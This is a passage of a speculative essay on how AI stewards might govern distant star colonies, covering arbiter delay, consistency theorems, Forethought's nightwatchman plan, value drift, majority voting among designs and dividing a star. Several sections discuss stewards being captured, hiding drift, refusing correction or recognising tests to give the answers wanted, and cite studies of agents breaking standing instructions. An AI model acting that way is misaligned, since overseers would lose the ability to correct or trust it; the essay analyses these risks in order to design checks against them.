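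That result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that changes in the colony are unpredictable. Home can foresee that Far's population will grow by 1% a year and allow for it, so σ² should cover only the changes home can't foresee. A steward that forecasts well makes σ² smaller.

The steward's values also have to wander in no particular direction. Capture is different, because it pushes the steward steadily towards the lineage it lives among. If the push is b a year, it adds (2Db)² to the local error, and the local steward does better only when

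$$D < \frac{\sigma^2 - \tau^2}{2b^2}.$$

With σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the limit is 37.5 light-years, so Near should rely on its local steward and Far on home. This reverses the usual expectation that remote colonies need more local control. However, home could learn to allow for a steady push, and then only the part it hasn't noticed would count.

Corrections also have to work. A steward that has drifted might report that all is well, or refuse to change. Without any corrections, its error after T years is Tτ². In Far after a thousand years, that is 1,000τ², compared with 80σ² for the arbiter, so the local steward does better only if τ² is less than 8% of σ². The model also treats an error about facts as no worse than an equal error about values. Drift in home's own values hurts both arrangements, because home also sends the corrections.

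The comparison varies by subject. Food stocks and housing change quickly, and a steward has little reason to become biased about them. The contentment of servant minds may change slowly, and everyone around Far's steward wants it to give the same answer about whether they are content. So Home is better placed to rule on the minds than on the housing.

None of this covers disputes between colonies, where the local steward also relies on old information. When it decides, home knows Near as it was 12 years ago and Far as it was 40 years ago, a combined delay of 52 years. Far's steward knows Far as it is today and Near as it was 50 years ago. Home is about as well informed as Far's steward, so its advantage in a dispute over the star has to come from neutrality.

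### Why judges out of contact cannot always agree

If every system had its own judge, could the judges at least keep their rulings consistent? Computer scientists have a similar problem when they store the same records in several places. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no web service can guarantee three things together: consistent records, an answer to every request, and both of these even when messages between its machines get lost. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it, and people now call the result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. ("Partition" here means a break in communication and has nothing to do with dividing resources.)

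The proof is short. In terms of the two colonies, it goes like this:

1. The stewards in Near and Far both keep a register of who owns the star. At the start, both registers list no owner.
2. All messages between the stewards get lost.
3. Near claims the star. Near's steward has to respond, so it records Near as the owner and confirms the claim.
4. Somebody in Far then asks who owns the star. Far's steward has heard nothing, so its position is exactly what it would be if Near had made no claim. It has to respond, and it answers that nobody owns the star.
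5. That answer is wrong, so the registers aren't consistent.

Being superintelligent doesn't help, because the steward in Far has no evidence to be intelligent about.

Gilbert and Lynch show that a service can still be consistent if it doesn't always have to answer. With a single arbiter, one machine keeps the official record, and all the others forward requests to it and wait. Alternatively, a service can answer every request if some answers can be out of date. They also describe a compromise in which each machine sends a request to the centre, waits long enough for a message to go there and back, and then answers from its latest copy if no reply has arrived. Once messages get through again, the copies come back into agreement within a fixed time. Far's steward would have to wait 80 years for a reply from home before answering from its own copy.

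The theorem applies when colonies lose contact, for instance because a relay fails or a war cuts them off. Light delay alone isn't enough, because Gilbert and Lynch set no deadline for an answer, and even a reply after 80 years counts.

When stewards have to answer by a deadline, a long communication delay is nearly as bad as having no contact. Suppose the stewards in Near and Far must each respond within 24 years. Near claims the star in year 0, and its steward confirms the claim by year 24. If somebody in Far then asks who owns the star, Far's steward has to answer by year 48, two years before any news of the claim can arrive.

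This is a problem only where the right answer depends on recent events, such as who claimed the star first. If the code had always required colonies to share any star equally far from both, the two stewards would agree without exchanging a message. An arbiter therefore has less to do when the code can settle more questions in advance.

### One authority, different rules

Economists have studied a related choice between central and local government. The best-known result is Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem. *Optimal fiscal federalism*, a paper on layers of government, explains the theorem as a trade-off. A central government provides the same services everywhere even though places differ, while local governments ignore benefits that spill over their borders. Without spillovers, local government is preferable.

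To illustrate the trade-off, suppose Near and Far each spend part of their output on watching for self-replicating machines, and each colony's watching protects both. If each considered only its own safety, Near would spend 2% and Far 6%. If they also counted each other's safety, each would spend s percentage points more. The loss is the squared gap between what a colony spends and what it should spend, summed over both colonies.

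- If each colony decides for itself, both spend s too little, and the loss is 2s².
- If home sets the same level for both, the best it can do is the midpoint. Each colony is then 2 points off, and the loss is 8.

With no spillover, s is zero and separate decisions are perfect. Once s is above 2, even a uniform rule from home does better.

But home may not have to set the same level for both. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, trace the trouble with central government to its politics rather than to uniform provision. When everyone shares the cost of local spending, citizens of different places have conflicting interests, and their representatives fight over them in the legislature. In an earlier version of the paper, Besley and Coate let a central government provide different levels in different places, and conclude that the disadvantages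 earlier writers saw in centralisation disappear if governments are benevolent.

A steward is as close to a benevolent government as we could hope for. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't require it to treat Near and Far identically, because their cases differ. In the example, home would tell each colony to spend exactly the right amount, so there would be no loss.

Delay brings some of the loss back. If the right level in each colony changes randomly with variance σ² a year, following home's instructions loses 24σ² in Near and 80σ² in Far, or 104σ² in total. With s at 3, separate decisions lose 18, so home does better as long as σ is below about 0.4 percentage points a year. A tailored rule from home therefore beats local choice when spillovers are large and conditions change slowly.

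Some politics also remains. A steward has no legislature, but each lineage has a reason to exaggerate its needs if other lineages help pay for them.

### Rule at a distance on Earth

Burke told Parliament that three thousand miles of ocean were bound to weaken its authority in America. Months went by between an order and its execution, and a whole policy could fail because nobody was there to clear up one detail. He thought every large empire had this problem. The Ottoman sultan couldn't rule Egypt as he ruled Thrace, so, Burke said, he "governs with a loose rein, that he may govern at all".

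Burke also described how British ministers tried to punish Massachusetts by taking away its government, expecting the prospect of anarchy to make the colony submit. Instead, the colonists went nearly a year without a governor, a council or judges, and learned that they could manage. An arbiter that withdrew its services from a disobedient colony would risk showing the colony that it could manage without the arbiter. Burke advised against treating every claim to an exemption as rebellion, because people who are told that any disagreement is treason will conclude that obedience is slavery.

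The Spanish empire had a legal way of claiming an exemption. An official who received a bad order could declare "I obey but do not comply". Phelan traces this formula to the Roman idea that a ruler can't will an injustice, in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (2018), a translation of a 1960 essay. The official acknowledged the king's authority but took responsibility for postponing the order until the king knew the facts. He had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies in Spain, which could change the order or send it again, and he could then use the formula a second time. If he misjudged, he could lose his post or go to prison.

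This sounds like a sensible arrangement for a local steward, and Phelan credits the flexible bureaucracy, along with the Church, with keeping the empire stable for three centuries with little military force. But his main example is troubling. An epidemic in Mexico between 1576 and 1579 killed a huge number of Indigenous people, and the survivors had to do more and more forced work to feed the colony. Royal decrees in 1601 and 1609 would have drastically cut their workload. The viceroys and the high court saw the point of the decrees but feared famine in the cities, so they formally accepted them without carrying them out.

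They may have been right about the famine, but Indigenous people suffered from the delay, and the officials who decided on it were Spaniards governing a colony that had to be profitable for Spaniards. If home ordered Far to stop owning its servant minds, Far's steward could reply that the economy would collapse, and each round of that argument would take 80 years. The formula is safer if a steward can use it only once for each order, and never for an order that protects some people in its system from the others.

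The Crown partly protected itself against officials who misled it by having viceroys, judges, bishops and treasury officials all write to the Council directly, so no single official controlled what it heard. Home could do the same by putting several independent stewards in each system. However, the Council wasted some of this information. According to Phelan, it wanted uniform practice across the empire, often sent the same decree to every high court, and sometimes treated the Philippines like another Mexico. Oates assumed this kind of uniformity, but here the Council chose it, and a steward needn't make the same choice.

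Distance also makes it harder for people to influence whoever governs them. David Stasavage's *When Distance Mattered* (2010) found that geographically large European states between 1250 and 1750 tended to have weaker representative assemblies than compact ones. Stasavage argues that representation was hard to sustain while travel and communication were costly. If one of Far's people sent a complaint home at 30, they would be 110 when the answer came.

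An AI arbiter differs from these governments in three ways. The arbiter at home can send Far a copy of itself with the same values and nearly the same knowledge, but Madrid couldn't put a copy of the Council in Mexico City. The arbiter could also receive a nearly complete record of life in Far, so its information would be old but detailed, while Madrid was often ignorant of conditions in its colonies. Finally, an arbiter doesn't need tax revenue or prestige from its colonies, although the people at home might.

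The arbiter's position is also worse than the Crown's in other ways. Spanish officials wanted promotion and feared dismissal, but a local steward has no career. The Crown could send an inspector, who would arrive within months. A new steward transmitted from Home would take 40 years to reach Far, and the old one would have to agree to run it. The Space Review argues that jurisdiction weakens with distance once the facts change before instructions arrive. The Spanish empire already had this problem with delays of months.

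### Forbidding settlement

If ruling distant colonies is this difficult, an arbiter might prefer not to have any. The economist Robin Hanson predicts this in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. He expects a strong world government to emerge over the next few centuries and to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten that control because they could grow as fast as they liked, let their values drift, and outcompete the industries at home. Distant colonists couldn't take an equal part in government without slowing it down. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo every success elsewhere, so the government "may be strongly tempted" to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit.

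Hanson is describing people who want to keep control, and he adds that independent colonies would lower the status of those in charge. A well-meaning steward wouldn't care about its status, but it might still want a ban for safety, since one reckless system could endanger all the others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space risks totalitarian government, both on Earth and beyond it, and catastrophic wars between planets. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes those risks seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce them, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually a federation. A permanent ban could itself bring about part of what Deudney fears, because somebody would have to watch everyone who might build a starship.

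A ban also has to work every time. If it stops 999 attempts out of 1,000 and people make one attempt a year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that thousands of people a year escape North Korea, which has the world's strictest limits on emigration. Wright and colleagues calculate that a spacefaring species could fill the galaxy in less than a billion years, so one escape could eventually matter a great deal.

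Leaving a star system takes far more energy than crossing a border, however, and a steward in the same system could see the preparations and stop them. A ban is therefore quite practical while everyone still lives around one star. But under a permanent ban, Near and Far would never exist, nor would any of the ways of life that people might have worked out there. That seems a lot to give up to avoid disputes, though a temporary ban might be justified if the steward needed time to write a code or to make local stewards more reliable.

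Once Near and Far exist, home has lost that advantage. Burke considered a similar proposal, to slow the growth of the American colonies by granting no more land. He predicted that people would settle without grants, that Britain couldn't garrison every part of the wilderness, and that the disowned settlers would soon forget their government and might come back as enemies. If home ruled that nobody may have the contested star, it would still need somebody there to keep Far out, just as it would if it gave the star to Near. Far would also have reason to suspect the ruling, because a ban on new colonies protects home's authority.

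Home has the most influence over settlers just before they leave. It can let a voyage go ahead on the condition that the ship carries a local steward and everyone aboard accepts the common code.

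## A federation of local stewards

If every ship leaves home with a local steward and a common code, the settlers already have most of what a federation needs. Each steward enforces the code and everything else is decided locally, so nobody in Far has to wait 80 years for a ruling. But everyone depends on stewards that have been separated for centuries to keep applying the code in the same way.

### When many instances are one steward

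An AI steward's instances in several star systems could be one steward in different senses. They might share the same values, give the same ruling whenever they have the same facts, or carry out one another's orders. Any two of these can be true without the third.

Suppose Near's steward forbids torture because it cares about the victims, while Far's steward forbids it only because the code does. They give the same ruling in every case and obey each other, but their values differ, and nobody would notice unless somebody repealed the ban. A steward with worse motives could also give the right rulings for centuries because it expected home to replace it if it didn't.

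Two stewards could have the same values and obey each other, yet still rule differently. For example, they might have the same facts about the brains of Far's connected children but disagree about how many times to count a joy that ten of the children share.

Finally, two perfect copies with the same values and rulings might, with good reason, ignore each other's orders. An order from Near relies on facts about Far that are a century old by the time it arrives, and an impostor could have sent it.

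A federation doesn't need obedience, but its stewards must rule alike wherever the code applies. Home can test for this by sending Far's steward a batch of invented cases and comparing the answers with its own. If the two would disagree on one case in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a batch of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. But the answers take 80 years to come back, and a steward that recognises a test can give the answers Home wants. So the steward's values matter too, because they determine what it does in cases nobody thought to include.

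### A nightwatchman on every ship

Forethought's proposal of August 2026 is a detailed plan for the enforcement half of such a federation. It develops a remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people from force and theft, upholds contracts and does nothing else. The plan works like this:

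1. People agree on the nightwatchman's design and rules before anyone leaves. Forethought would delay settlement to allow time for this, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, so that the designers know which dangers are real.
2. Every ship that leaves the Solar System carries a nightwatchman.
3. In the new colony, the nightwatchman stays more powerful than everyone else combined. It monitors heavy industry and inspects any new superintelligence, which must either share its goals or be unable to interfere with it.
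4. It enforces a short code and otherwise lets people govern themselves. To do this, it or a delegate it trusts can audit how people use computers and other resources.
5. It stops any ship from leaving the colony without a copy of itself aboard, or in breach of rules against racing for resources.
6. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.
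7. It might switch itself off once people have settled every system they can reach, and ideally once the expansion of the universe has cut the galaxies off from one another.

Forethought adds two optional duties, collecting taxes for public goods and enforcing contracts between distant systems.

The rule about onward ships addresses Stone's worry about settlers who spread beyond the reach of any governing system. Forethought would exempt slow ships and ships without self-replicating machinery, which pose no threat. But the nightwatchman has to be aboard the first ship that could win a race for resources or start a galactic catastrophe. If the nightwatchman followed later, the settlers might outrun or overpower it.

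The plan also requires extraordinary reliability. Forethought asks for nightwatchmen so dependable that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. Home, Near and Far would need three nightwatchmen. Over ten thousand years, that makes 300 nightwatchman-centuries, so a failure rate of one in 30,000 per century gives an expected 0.01 failures. Ten billion systems over a million years make 10¹⁴ nightwatchman-centuries, and the failure rate would have to be about one in 10¹⁶ to do as well. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything like this today, but thinks that backups, error correction and formally verified software might get there. (Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says.)

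#### Its authors' doubts

Besides the danger of making a bad code permanent, Forethought worries about surveillance. The nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch ships or disable it, so it might need to watch every large industrial site in the system. Some people would find life less valuable under such a guard, even if it rarely acted. How much it has to watch depends on the size of the smallest machine that can launch a ship at nearly the speed of light, which nobody knows yet.

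The switch-off date would limit the surveillance. Most people who ever live might live after the galaxies have lost contact, so perhaps only a small fraction would have a nightwatchman. That doesn't help Near or Far, because they will never drift out of contact and a catastrophe in one could always reach the other. Forethought also concedes that switching the nightwatchmen off would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering.

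Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. That's the right condition, because no one in the colony could remove a nightwatchman that enforced more than that. But it is hard to meet, because even if a proof shows that a program follows its specification, the specification contains words such as "torture" and "own", and somebody has to decide what they mean in cases the designers never imagined.

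*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for a similar guardian on Earth, suggests giving the artificial superintelligence (ASI) instructions for resolving ambiguities. For example, it could simulate an agreed panel of people and adopt whatever they would agree on. Every local steward could carry the same simulated panel, which would make their rulings more alike. But a panel from before the first launch would know nothing about servant minds or connected brains. Far's steward would have to explain them, and its explanation could determine the panel's answer.

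#### Stewards that do more, and stewards that never change

Forethought contrasts its plan with one in which a wise sovereign AI makes every important decision in each system. In Far, this AI could decide how many servant minds there should be and how to raise children. Its decisions might be better than the people's, but Far would no longer govern itself. The federation would also be harder to hold together, because stewards that make more rulings have more chances to diverge from their neighbours.

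A federation could instead send out identical copies whose values nobody can alter, not even the copies themselves in response to new evidence. These would be very hard to corrupt. But if their designers had overlooked some kind of suffering, the copies would overlook it for as long as they lasted. Forethought's plan allows amendments for this reason and accepts the risk that somebody will abuse them.

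A local steward doesn't need overwhelming force to cure diseases or give advice, so a colony could let it use force only to uphold the code. The steward would still have two jobs, caring for people and enforcing the code, and these jobs can conflict.

### Advocate or guardian

In year 0, Far's steward learns that Far plans to create the servant minds. The steward has looked after Far's people since their ship landed, and they want these minds very much. The plan breaks the common code because Far intends to own the minds and to design them so that they never object to anything. The steward would look for a reading of the code that allows the plan if it acted as Far's advocate, but it would stop the plan or insist on changes if it acted as the code's guardian.

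It isn't clear whom the advocate should speak for. The servant minds will live in Far too, and with ten billion of them and a billion people, they would be most of the population in the steward's care. But they would ask the steward to leave everything as it is, just as Far's people do. Near hears of the practice in year 50 and its objection can't arrive before year 100, so for a century nearly everyone the steward talks to wants nothing to change.

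One solution is for the steward to argue as an advocate but act as a guardian. It tells Far from the start that the minds must be legally independent and able to complain. It also promises to send the strongest case for changing the code to both home and Near, along with all the facts, including those that hurt Far's case. Where the code is unclear, it chooses the reading that is easier to undo. If it isn't sure whether a design can really object to mistreatment, it might allow a few thousand such minds, but not billions, while it waits 80 years for home's opinion. Far loses something by waiting, but nobody could humanely undo the creation of billions of minds.

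#### How capture could happen

A steward can be captured, meaning that it sides with its own people against the code, without lying or meaning any harm. In year 10, Far's steward might accept that owning a mind means being able to sell it, so Far stops selling minds but keeps the power to delete them. In year 30, it might accept that the minds can object because there is a complaints office, although no mind has ever wanted to use it. By year 60, it might attribute Near's expected objection to ignorance. Home learns of the year 10 decision in year 50, and its correction arrives in year 90, after the steward has made the other two decisions.

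Capture is hard to distinguish from local knowledge, because a steward that understands Far well will also sometimes rule in Far's favour when home wouldn't have. Home could send it the same case with the colonies swapped, so that Near is making the minds, and see whether the ruling changes. Home could also check how often the steward's close decisions favour Far. If each of 20 was equally likely to go either way, the chance that all of them favoured Far would be about one in a million. That wouldn't prove capture, since Far might have been right each time, but home should then review each decision.

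*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested present-day AI agents on long programming tasks, with a standing instruction to put one value above another, such as efficiency above security. The agents were much more likely to break the instruction when it went against values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, than when it favored them. Pressure and the build-up of earlier material in the task also seemed to contribute. If a steward's strongest value is care for the people around it, it may be most likely to break the federation's code when following it would hurt those people. The agents were writing software, though, and a steward could be much better trained for conflicts of this kind.

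#### Dividing the job

Courts avoid the conflict between advocate and judge by giving the two jobs to different people, and a colony could give them to different stewards. One would speak for Far's people, another for the servant minds, and a guardian would rule on the code. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests splitting the guardian as well, so that one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the guardian's powers, and a third carries it out.

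It also describes an American and a Chinese watchman that each police the other side. By analogy, Near could design Far's guardian and Far could design Near's. Neither guardian would start out fond of the people it polices, but each might adopt its designers' views. The guardian Near designed, for example, would probably regard servant minds as slaves regardless of the code. Guardians from home would be more neutral in this dispute, unless home wanted something from the colonies.

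Separate roles would slow capture down. They wouldn't prevent it for ever, because the guardian would also spend a thousand years among Far's people.

### Keeping values fixed

Unlike capture, steward drift needn't favour anybody. The case for local stewards over a distant arbiter depends partly on how slowly stewards drift. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) that drift could be extremely slow, because digital information doesn't have to degrade as it passes from one generation to the next. An institution run by AI could therefore preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years or more.

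The method is to keep several copies and compare them. Suppose a steward's values fill a file of a trillion bits, and every bit in every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Call that chance p. With three copies, the steward checks each bit once a year and restores whichever value the majority has. The majority is wrong only if two copies have flipped the same bit. There are three ways to choose the two copies, so the chance is about

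$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

With five copies, three have to flip, and there are ten ways to choose them, so the chance is about 10p³. Each extra pair of copies multiplies the protection:

| Copies | Wrong bits that get past the check |
|---|---|
| 1 | a million a year |
| 3 | 3 a year |
| 5 | one in 100,000 years |
| 7 | one in about 30 billion years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. But a burst of radiation might damage several at once, and somebody with access to all of them could change them on purpose. Accidents are easier to guard against than deliberate changes, because a colony can spread its copies over many moons and habitats.

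A steward's values could still change without any copying errors. The argument is simplest if those values are stored separately from what the steward learns, but in today's neural networks the same billions of numbers hold both what a system knows and how it tends to behave. The values of a steward built that way might therefore change as it learns about Far. To guard against this, the colony could store a complete copy of the original steward, wake it every century, and let it check or replace the one in charge.

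A steward reset to its original version would need a briefing on everything that had happened since the launch, and the drifted steward might have written most of the records. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that AI agents often take on the drift of weaker agents when given those agents' past work as context, and fail to return to the original goal. So the colony should brief the reset steward from raw recordings and interviews, including some with people who complained, and withhold its predecessor's explanations until it has formed a view.

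### Whether identical stewards rule alike

Even if the stewards in Near and Far are perfect copies, they may interpret the code differently. Identical programs are certain to give the same answer only if they receive the same input and make no random choices. The stewards' inputs differ because each has spent a thousand years in a different society.

For instance, the common code requires that minds people create can object to mistreatment. In Near, every head holds one mind, so a steward there can ask each one in private. In Far, a connected child's unhappiness might fade as the other children's contentment spreads to it, before the child could put it into words. Far's steward has to decide whether the child ever objected. It will probably look at its earlier decisions in similar cases, which never came up in Near. After enough of these decisions, the same code means different things in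 the two colonies.

Nobody can yet measure whether copies of a superintelligent steward would make the same judgments, but researchers have tested whether one language model does so when run many times. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, the same questions five times with unchanged settings, including a low level of randomness. Over half of the questions got inconsistent answers on a subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a message, while both models stayed highly consistent on mathematics. Several emojis can suit the same message, so this is weak evidence about moral judgments, but it shows that identical copies can disagree where no answer is clearly right.

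How much the stewards disagree depends on the model. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models in Korean on everyday decisions in students' lives, and found that some reversed their own decisions much more often than others. Making the models separate facts, assumptions and evaluations before deciding reduced the instability. *Stable Personas* (2026) found more stability. It had models play characters of low, moderate or high intensity, and differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how they came across. That share is small partly because the characters were designed to differ so much.

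A shift in one direction is a greater danger to a federation than random disagreement, because random disagreement averages out and a designer can switch the randomness off. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and let them talk to each other. Few seemed to drift, only 1.9% with GPT-4o, even on the stricter of two measures. But those who started balanced between "survival" values, which stress security, and "self-expression" values often ended up closer to survival. The direction was the same across models, though the size of the shift varied. The measure of individual drift compared each person's whole history with their first two conversations, so it would miss any change that had already happened by then.

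Home could make the same mistake by comparing Far's steward only with that steward's own first reports from the colony. It would then miss whatever changed on the voyage or soon after landing, so it should compare the steward with the original instead.

These experiments can't show how fast a steward would drift. The models are far less capable than a steward would be, the tests are short, and some of them measure how well a model plays a character rather than what it values. The results still undermine the idea that copying a program is enough to copy its judgment.

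Identical copies are easier to check. If Far's steward records every fact it used and makes no random choices, home can run the same case on its own copy and should get the same ruling. If the ruling differs, Far's steward has changed or left something out of its record. This test can't catch a steward that rules correctly on slanted facts, so home also needs independent sources in Far.

### One design or many

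A flaw in a shared design would affect every colony, and the stewards would be too powerful for the colonists to resist. Forethought suggests building nightwatchmen in very different ways to enforce the same rules, but points out that more designs mean a higher chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and flaws in different designs are independent. With k designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, and the chance that all are flawed is 0.01ᵏ.

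| Designs | At least one is flawed | All are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 39% | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

If each design has a 1% chance of being flawed, the expected number of flawed stewards among 50 colonies is 0.5, whether the colonies share one design or each use their own. With a shared design, either all 50 stewards are flawed or, far more likely, none are. With 50 separate designs, there is a 39% chance that at least one steward is flawed, but almost no chance that more than a few are.

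So the better choice depends on how far the damage spreads. If a flawed steward lets its own people suffer, many designs are safer, since most colonies survive and can warn the others. If it lets somebody start vacuum decay, one failure would destroy everyone within reach, and 50 designs are about 40 times as dangerous as one.

There is a way to get most of both benefits. Every colony could have the same three designs and let the majority decide. The stewards would then fail only if at least two of the three designs were flawed, which has a probability of

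$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

That's 0.03%, much lower than with one design or 50. For the most dangerous experiments, the code could require all three designs to agree, so that a disaster would happen only if all three were flawed. A single flawed design could then block useful research, but needlessly banning an experiment does far less harm than a catastrophe.

The result depends on the three designs failing independently, which would be hard to achieve. The same civilisation would build all three, probably using the same science and perhaps the same earlier AI systems. If there's even a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to all three, that flaw accounts for most of the remaining risk. Home's tests wouldn't catch it, because every steward would give the same wrong answer and home would take their agreement as a good sign. The three also need a balance of force, so that any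 two can stop the third if it refuses to accept a vote.

### Changing the code

A federation also has to amend its code across the same delays. A single arbiter could announce a new rule, but if the lineages vote on it, each has to find out how the others voted.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026), a paper on when computers have to coordinate, uses the example of an election with three voters. Once two people have voted for the same candidate, anyone who has seen both votes can announce the winner without waiting for the third ballot, because it can't change the result. But while a deciding ballot might still arrive, nobody can make a final announcement that no candidate has a majority without closing the polls, an irrevocable decision that everybody has to respect.

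Suppose home, Near and Far have one vote each and a majority can add a rule. In year 0, home proposes a ban on some dangerous experiment and votes for it. Near receives the proposal in year 12, also votes for it, and knows at once that it has passed. Home finds out in year 24. The proposal reaches Far in year 40. If Far votes for it, Far also knows at once that it has passed. If Far votes against it, Far learns that it has lost in year 62, when Near's vote arrives. No steward ever has to retract a result it announced, but if Far votes against the ban, the ban applies in Near for 50 years before it applies in Far.

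A rule that passes "unless somebody objects" is much slower, because Far has to wait until any objection would have arrived. Both methods also need a fixed list of voters, or a colony that Far founded in year 30 could upset the count.

Majority voting is dangerous for Far because Near needs only home's support to ban servant minds, or anything else the two of them dislike. *A night-watchman ASI* proposes requiring a consensus of the major powers to amend its guardian's duties. The text would not name those powers, since today's might not matter in a century. Requiring consensus protects Far, but in a federation of a million systems it gives every one of them a veto.

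#### Why bans accumulate

Adding rules turns out to be much easier than removing them. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain the reason with a theorem about computer networks. Call a program monotonic if new information can only add to its results and never makes it withdraw one. In symbols, if S and T are sets of information and P(S) is what the program concludes from S, then

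$$S \subseteq T \quad \text{implies} \quad P(S) \subseteq P(T).$$

Under the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a network can produce consistent results without coordination if and only if the program is monotonic. The theorem complements the CAP theorem by identifying the tasks for which separated machines can be both consistent and available.

Adding bans is monotonic. If Near adopts ban A while Far adopts ban B, the news crosses on the way, and each colony ends up with both bans whichever it heard of first. Repeals don't work like that. Suppose the code contains an old ban. In year 0 home repeals it. In year 10 Far, which hasn't heard, has a scare and adopts the ban again. If each steward simply follows the latest message to reach it, this happens:

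- Near hears of the repeal in year 12 and of the new ban in year 60, so it ends up with the ban.
- Far adopts the ban in year 10 and hears of the repeal in year 40, so it ends up without the ban.

Far wanted the ban but is the only one of the three without it, because home also hears of the new ban after its own repeal. Dating every message would bring the three back into agreement, since Far's decision is the later one. But the banned activity would have been legal in Near for 48 years before becoming illegal again.

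Programmers can mark an item as deleted, using a marker called a tombstone, instead of erasing it. The list of tombstones only grows, so it merges as easily as a list of additions. A code could keep one list of bans and another of repeals, and a ban would be in force if it was on the first list but not the second. To bring back a repealed ban, a colony would have to add it as a new item.

Both lists would eventually match everywhere, but a steward still couldn't be sure that a ban was in force on the day it had to act. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the same problem in Amazon's shopping carts. Customers can add and remove items without coordination between machines, but checkout needs coordination because a late change would otherwise get lost. If Far's steward punishes someone in year 30 for breaking a ban that home repealed in year 0, it can't learn of the mistake until year 40. It could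 compensate the person then. That would be acceptable for a fine, but some punishments have no adequate compensation.

A federation this small can do better by having every repeal take effect 50 years after its adoption. No two of the three systems are more than 50 light-years apart, so unless a message gets lost, everyone knows about a repeal before it applies. A federation spanning the whole galaxy would have to wait around 100,000 years.

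Without a device like this, a code that is easy to keep consistent tends only to grow. If each of a million systems adds one ban every thousand years, there will be ten million bans after ten thousand years, including many adopted in a panic that everyone now regrets. The code is meant to leave people free, and the accumulating bans would slowly defeat that purpose.

Expiry dates could prevent this. Each new ban would lapse after, say, 500 years unless a vote renewed it, and every steward would know the date without needing a message. Renewals are easy to reconcile, because a steward that hears of several keeps the latest expiry date. A renewal would have to pass at least 50 years before the ban lapsed, so that the news could reach every steward in time. The bans on torture and on experiments that could destroy other systems should have no expiry date, because otherwise a lost renewal message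 would be enough to end them.

News of a ban also arrives late. Merging the lists means the stewards eventually agree, but it can't undo an experiment that somebody in Far ran before the warning arrived. To prevent that, Far's steward would have to require permission for whole classes of experiments, including ones that nobody has yet found a reason to ban.

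## Dividing resources among lineages

The common code can forbid lineages from taking what belongs to others, but only once someone has decided what belongs to whom. A partition decides this for every star, planet and cloud of gas. It could end the quarrel over the unsettled star if the colonies can find a fair rule for dividing it and a border that holds, but it can't end the quarrel over servant minds, because Near objects to them wherever they are.

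People have divided territory they knew almost nothing about. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which negotiated a treaty splitting the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps, only accounts of one trip to the Caribbean. The line they drew is why Brazilians speak Portuguese, and the people already living there had no say. A steward would have much better maps, but it would know very little about the lineages that will live on either side of the line.

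### Five rules for one star

There are five obvious rules for dividing the star:

- First come: whoever arrives first keeps what they can hold.
- Equal shares per lineage.
- Equal shares per head.
- Bargaining: the lineages get whatever they can agree on.
- Staged release: the steward hands out part of the star now and keeps the rest for later.

Suppose Far gets a share s of the star's matter and energy, and Near gets the rest. Far is short of room, so its benefit is proportional to its share. Near has less use for each extra piece, so its benefit is the square root of its share:

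$$u_F = s, \qquad u_N = \sqrt{1-s}.$$

Equal division sets s at 1/2.

The usual model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash wanted a rule that wastes nothing, treats the parties alike if their positions are alike, doesn't depend on the units used to measure benefit, and gives the same result if an option it wouldn't select is removed. He proved that the only such rule is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. If both would get nothing in that case, the product is $s\sqrt{1-s}$. Its square is $s^2 - s^3$, with slope $s(2-3s)$, so the maximum is at s = 2/3.

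A steward that wanted the greatest total benefit would maximise $s + \sqrt{1-s}$ instead. The total stops rising when $2\sqrt{1-s} = 1$, which gives $s = 3/4$.

| Rule | Far's share | Far's benefit | Near's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Nash bargain | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Greatest total | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

First come gives everything to one colony, and the total is then 1 whoever wins, before counting the cost of getting there.

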